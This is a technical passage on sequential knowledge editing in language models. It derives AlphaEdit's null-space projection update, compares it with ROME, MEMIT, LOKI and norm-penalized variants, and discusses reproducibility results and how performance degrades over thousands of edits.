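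Carrying the covariance matters less when a network can choose its own keys. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) uses recursive least squares to store the outputs of a transformer's layers so that later layers can read them. In models with 400 million parameters, perplexity rose by 0.06 when the delta rule replaced recursive least squares, and by 0.07 when plain outer products, as in Kohonen's memory, replaced it. A standard transformer without the memory was 0.78 worse, so nearly all the benefit came from having a memory at all. Interference also has less time to build up than in the distractor experiment, because each memory receives only one write per layer.

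### AlphaEdit's projection

The methods so far protect ordinary text by penalizing changes to its outputs. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead restricts the update itself. It computes the eigenvectors of C, discards those with eigenvalues above 10⁻², and makes the rest the columns of a matrix U. The matrix P = UUᵀ then projects any vector onto directions along which the preserved keys have only small components. AlphaEdit allows only updates of the form Δ = BP, where B is any matrix of the same size as the weight matrix.

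If the remaining eigenvalues were exactly zero, PK₀ would be zero too, and no choice of B could change the preserved outputs. The preservation term is then unnecessary. Fang and colleagues minimize

‖BPK_E − R‖² + ‖BP‖² + ‖BPK_p‖²,

where K_E and R hold the new keys and residuals, and K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. The middle term keeps the update small, and the last one penalizes changes to facts that the editor has already written. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero, and using P² = P, gives

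(BPK_E − R)K_EᵀP + BP + BPK_pK_pᵀP = 0.

Collecting the terms that contain BP and solving for it gives the update:

Δ = RK_EᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K_EK_EᵀP + I)⁻¹.

For a first edit with a single fact, this simplifies to

Δ = r(Pk*)ᵀ / (1 + k*ᵀPk*).

The result is again a rank-one matrix, but with Pk* where ROME has C⁻¹k*. ROME divides the key's component along each eigenvector by the eigenvalue, so a heavily used direction makes a small but nonzero contribution. AlphaEdit keeps the component unchanged if the eigenvalue is below the threshold and removes it otherwise. Adding ‖Δ‖² to MEMIT's objective and letting the weight on preservation grow without limit gives the same formula, if we treat the eigenvalues below the threshold as zero.

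With a threshold of 2 in the running example, P keeps the second direction and removes the first. For k₁ = (1, 1), the row vector is (0, 0.5), so the edit adds half of r to the output for k₁. It does not change the output for (2, 0) but changes the output for (0, 1) by 0.5r, for a total disturbance of 0.25‖r‖². For k₂ = (1, 0), Pk₂ is zero, so AlphaEdit makes no edit. ROME would write this fact in full, but with a disturbance of 4‖r‖².

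For an edit to the first of these keys, k₁, the weighted approach disturbs the sampled keys less. A ROME edit at half strength has the row vector (0.1, 0.4) and a disturbance of 0.20‖r‖², compared with 0.25‖r‖² for AlphaEdit. When C is invertible, ROME's row vector gives the smallest total squared disturbance for any given change at k*, so a single AlphaEdit edit can't do better on this measure than a ROME edit of the same strength. Any advantage for AlphaEdit must come from the penalty on the update's size, from the way edits accumulate, or from protection that total squared disturbance doesn't measure.

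### When C has full rank

The ROME formula requires C to be invertible, while AlphaEdit requires C to have some eigenvalues that are zero or close to it. If C is invertible, every nonzero update changes at least one preserved output, so an exact projection would be P = 0 and AlphaEdit could not edit anything. This happens in the running example, where the eigenvalues of C are 4 and 1, both above the threshold of 10⁻².

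The threshold makes editing possible but weakens the guarantee. Fang and colleagues prove that the outputs for preserved knowledge don't change when the eigenvalues are exactly zero. With the threshold, the disturbance tr(ΔCΔᵀ) can be as large as 0.01 times the sum of the squared entries of Δ. This is small for one edit, but it can grow over a long series of edits as Δ gets larger.

Like λ in MEMIT, the threshold depends on the scale of C. The published formula uses the sum K₀K₀ᵀ, but the saved statistics that editors usually load contain an average. The threshold probably applies to the average, because the same value would keep far fewer directions with a sum over millions of tokens. Eskandar and colleagues used a threshold of 2 × 10⁻² in their AlphaEdit runs.

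AlphaEdit blocks changes along the directions that ordinary text uses heavily, but only penalizes changes to earlier edits. New facts must all share the directions that P retains, which become more crowded as edits accumulate.

### How AlphaEdit performs over thousands of edits

Fang and colleagues wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into three models in successive batches of 100. The table gives efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores after the last batch.

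| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 / 10.6 / 89.5 | 16.2 / 18.6 / 83.1 | 22.2 / 24.3 / 78.5 |
| ROME | 64.4 / 61.4 / 49.4 | 57.5 / 54.2 / 52.1 | 54.6 / 51.2 / 52.7 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 / 64.7 / 51.6 | 98.6 / 95.5 / 63.6 | 94.7 / 85.8 / 60.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 | 99.8 / 96.4 / 75.5 | 99.5 / 94.0 / 66.4 |

AlphaEdit outperforms MEMIT by a very large margin on Llama-3-8B but by a modest one on the GPT models. It still affects similar subjects, and its neighborhood score on Llama-3-8B drops by more than 21 points. This drop is consistent with the limits of the preservation guarantee, since ordinary text contains few keys like those of the neighboring subjects.

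Llama-3-8B kept its original performance on six general language tasks through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, while the other methods had ruined it by about 2,000. Fang and colleagues also added the projection to MEMIT and two related methods, and report average improvements of 28% in editing scores and 43% on the general tasks. These improvements are better evidence for the projection itself than the comparison between complete methods is.

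Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the original code on the same three models. Efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores after 2,000 edits came out within about a point of the published ones. (Their background section prints the ROME formula without C, which makes it the delta rule, and so describes ROME as having no explicit way to preserve other facts.)

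They then continued to 10,000 edits. The table's last column gives a separate measurement from *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, in which Gupta and colleagues also ran AlphaEdit for 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. All figures are efficacy scores.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits | 10,000 edits, Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
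| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 | 72.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 | 88.6 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 | – |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the projected space may be full at around 5,000 edits. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-J's efficacy of 97.8 over 10,000 facts, which means that at least 95% of the first 5,000 edits worked at the end of the series. If the model had lost half of them by the midpoint, the next 5,000 edits, all to other facts, would have had to restore them. The four models' scores at 5,000 edits are also nearly identical, although the models differ widely in size and key length. A fault in the runs or the evaluation at that point seems more likely, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real.

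The evidence of decline at 10,000 edits is stronger, at least for Llama-3-8B, where the two groups' scores agree to within about three points. Llama-3-8B also got worse at general tasks over the 10,000 edits. Its F1 score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its responses on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, worsened sharply after about 5,000 edits.

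The study also applied AlphaEdit to newer models. After 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5-3B reached an efficacy of 99.8 and lost only four points of neighborhood score, a better result than on any of the original models. Efficacy ended at 48.9 for Phi-3 and 45.3 for Gemma-2-2B. The Phi-3 result is hard to interpret because the unedited model already scored 46.4 on efficacy and 54.5 on neighborhood, both close to chance. Gemma-2 normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the token's representation, and Suresh and Hariharan think this invalidates the projection. But if the edit leaves an output unchanged, normalizing it gives the same result as before, so preservation should be unaffected. The more likely problem is the residual, which would be wrong if the search finds a target for the normalized output and the edit then writes that target into W.

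The edited models often produced incoherent text, with fluency scores 8% to 15% below the published ones, and this discrepancy remains unexplained. Replacing a faulty text-generation function brought the unedited models closer to the published figures but did not fix the edited ones. The problem did not show up in the probability scores that most editing papers rely on.

### Taking the projection from the weights

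AlphaEdit needs the same text statistics as ROME and MEMIT, but LOKI, the method of Eskandar and colleagues, computes its projection from W alone. W has more columns than rows, so some nonzero vectors x satisfy Wx = 0. These vectors, together with zero, form the null space of W, which has at least 4,800 dimensions in GPT-2 XL. LOKI requires every row of Δ to lie in this null space.

The argument for this choice is based on how training changes W. Each gradient step adds terms gkᵀ, where k is a key from the training text, so if W started near zero, its rows are combinations of training keys. Any direction orthogonal to all those keys must then be in the null space of W. Eskandar and colleagues prove this under the additional assumption that the keys changed little during training.

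The theorem shows that the null space of W contains every direction the keys don't use. This doesn't establish that the edits are safe, because safety would require the null space to contain only those directions. Suppose W is the single row (1, 0) and a stored key is (1, 1). The row (0, 1) lies in the null space of W, but adding it to W changes the output for that key from 1 to 2. If the training keys use every direction, the theorem holds trivially and gives no information about the null space.

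Measurements in five layers of Llama-3 and Mistral-7B provide some support, since the null space of W was closer to AlphaEdit's projected space than a random space of the same size was. In layer 4 of Llama-3, for instance, the distance was 2.42 for the null space and 4.28 for the random space. LOKI uses only part of the null space (1,000 directions for the zsRE experiments) because a smaller space interfered less with other knowledge.

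LOKI changes the weights by gradient descent rather than by a closed-form update, and it does not search separately for v*. For each fact, it first selects a few layers using a statistical measure of how strongly their activations depend on the input and the output. It then updates those layers, projecting each gradient step onto the null space and capping the size of the total change.

After 1,000 successive zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LOKI scored 0.89, averaged across accuracy on the edited prompts, accuracy on rewordings, and the rate of unchanged answers to unrelated prompts. AlphaEdit scored 0.76, ROME 0.03 and MEMIT zero. On Mistral-7B, LOKI scored 0.87 and AlphaEdit 0.76. The difference was larger with longer texts. After 600 corrections of false statements in generated biographies, Llama-3's perplexity on the corrected text was 1.14 with LOKI and about 9,000 with AlphaEdit.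 LOKI did less well on a test with descriptions of new entities, where a method that adds a memory network scored highest.

The projection accounts for much of this. Without it, the zsRE average fell from 0.89 to 0.71, and the share of unrelated prompts with unchanged answers fell from 0.88 to 0.49. But the experiment compared the projection only with no projection. Projecting onto a random space of 1,000 directions might also have helped, simply by restricting the directions in which the weights could change.

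### Penalizing the size of the update

A ROME edit minimizes the disturbance of the preserved outputs, which conflicts with keeping Δ small. Setting C to the identity gives the smallest Δ that delivers r. In the running example, the resulting row vector for k₁ is (0.5, 0.5), with squared length 0.5, while ROME's row (0.2, 0.8) has squared length 0.68. Protecting earlier edits increases the size further. For the second edit, the row's squared length is 1 with C fixed, 1.25 with k₁ included in C, and 2 with the exact constraint.

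Over a long series of edits, the norm of the edited matrix grows. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) edited GPT-2 XL with zsRE facts and found that the sum of the absolute values of the matrix's entries increased by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT. Fine-tuning changed the same sum by at most 0.27%.

Gupta and colleagues traced the effect of this growth on the rest of the model. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the norms of the edited matrices had grown more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit. A transformer adds the outputs of all its layers together, so larger outputs from a few layers reduce the relative influence of the others. In the unedited model, the MLP of layer 8 contributed about 1% of the total length of these outputs. It contributed 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. Together, the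 layers that MEMIT edited contributed 85%.

Their remedy is to add a third term to MEMIT's objective, λₙ‖Δ‖². The solution stays in closed form:

Δ = RK_Eᵀ(λC + K_EK_Eᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹.

This is the ridge regularization that also helps when the sample for C is small. The penalty applies to each batch's update, so it limits the size of that update but doesn't pull the matrix back toward the original weights.

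They combine it with a change to the search for v*. The usual search keeps raising the new answer's probability after the model has learned it. Theirs stops as soon as the new answer is the most probable one in every context the search uses. The table gives summary scores after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 74.2 | 67.9 | 50.1 |
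| MEMIT with the size penalty | 74.5 | 74.9 | 71.9 |
| MEMIT with the penalty and early stopping | 74.6 | 76.0 | 73.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.2 | 56.7 | 61.9 |
| AlphaEdit with early stopping | 76.3 | 72.9 | 72.8 |
| EMMET | 64.5 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| EMMET with early stopping | 73.4 | 77.4 | 74.4 |

The penalty keeps MEMIT from falling to chance on Llama-3-8B but makes almost no difference on GPT-2 XL. When early stopping was added, both Llama models kept roughly their original performance on six general tasks through all 10,000 edits. Gupta and colleagues note that the penalty helped much less with EMMET and with AlphaEdit, whose objective already contains such a penalty.

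Early stopping alone raises AlphaEdit's score by 7 to 16 points and EMMET's by 3 to 9, without changing how either method treats old keys. This is probably because stopping the search earlier generally gives a value closer to the layer's current output, so the residual is shorter and causes less disturbance. Xu and colleagues also shorten the change in the value by keeping only the entries of v* that matter most for the new fact. They report that ROME and MEMIT then preserve more than 70% of the model's general abilities over a series of edits.
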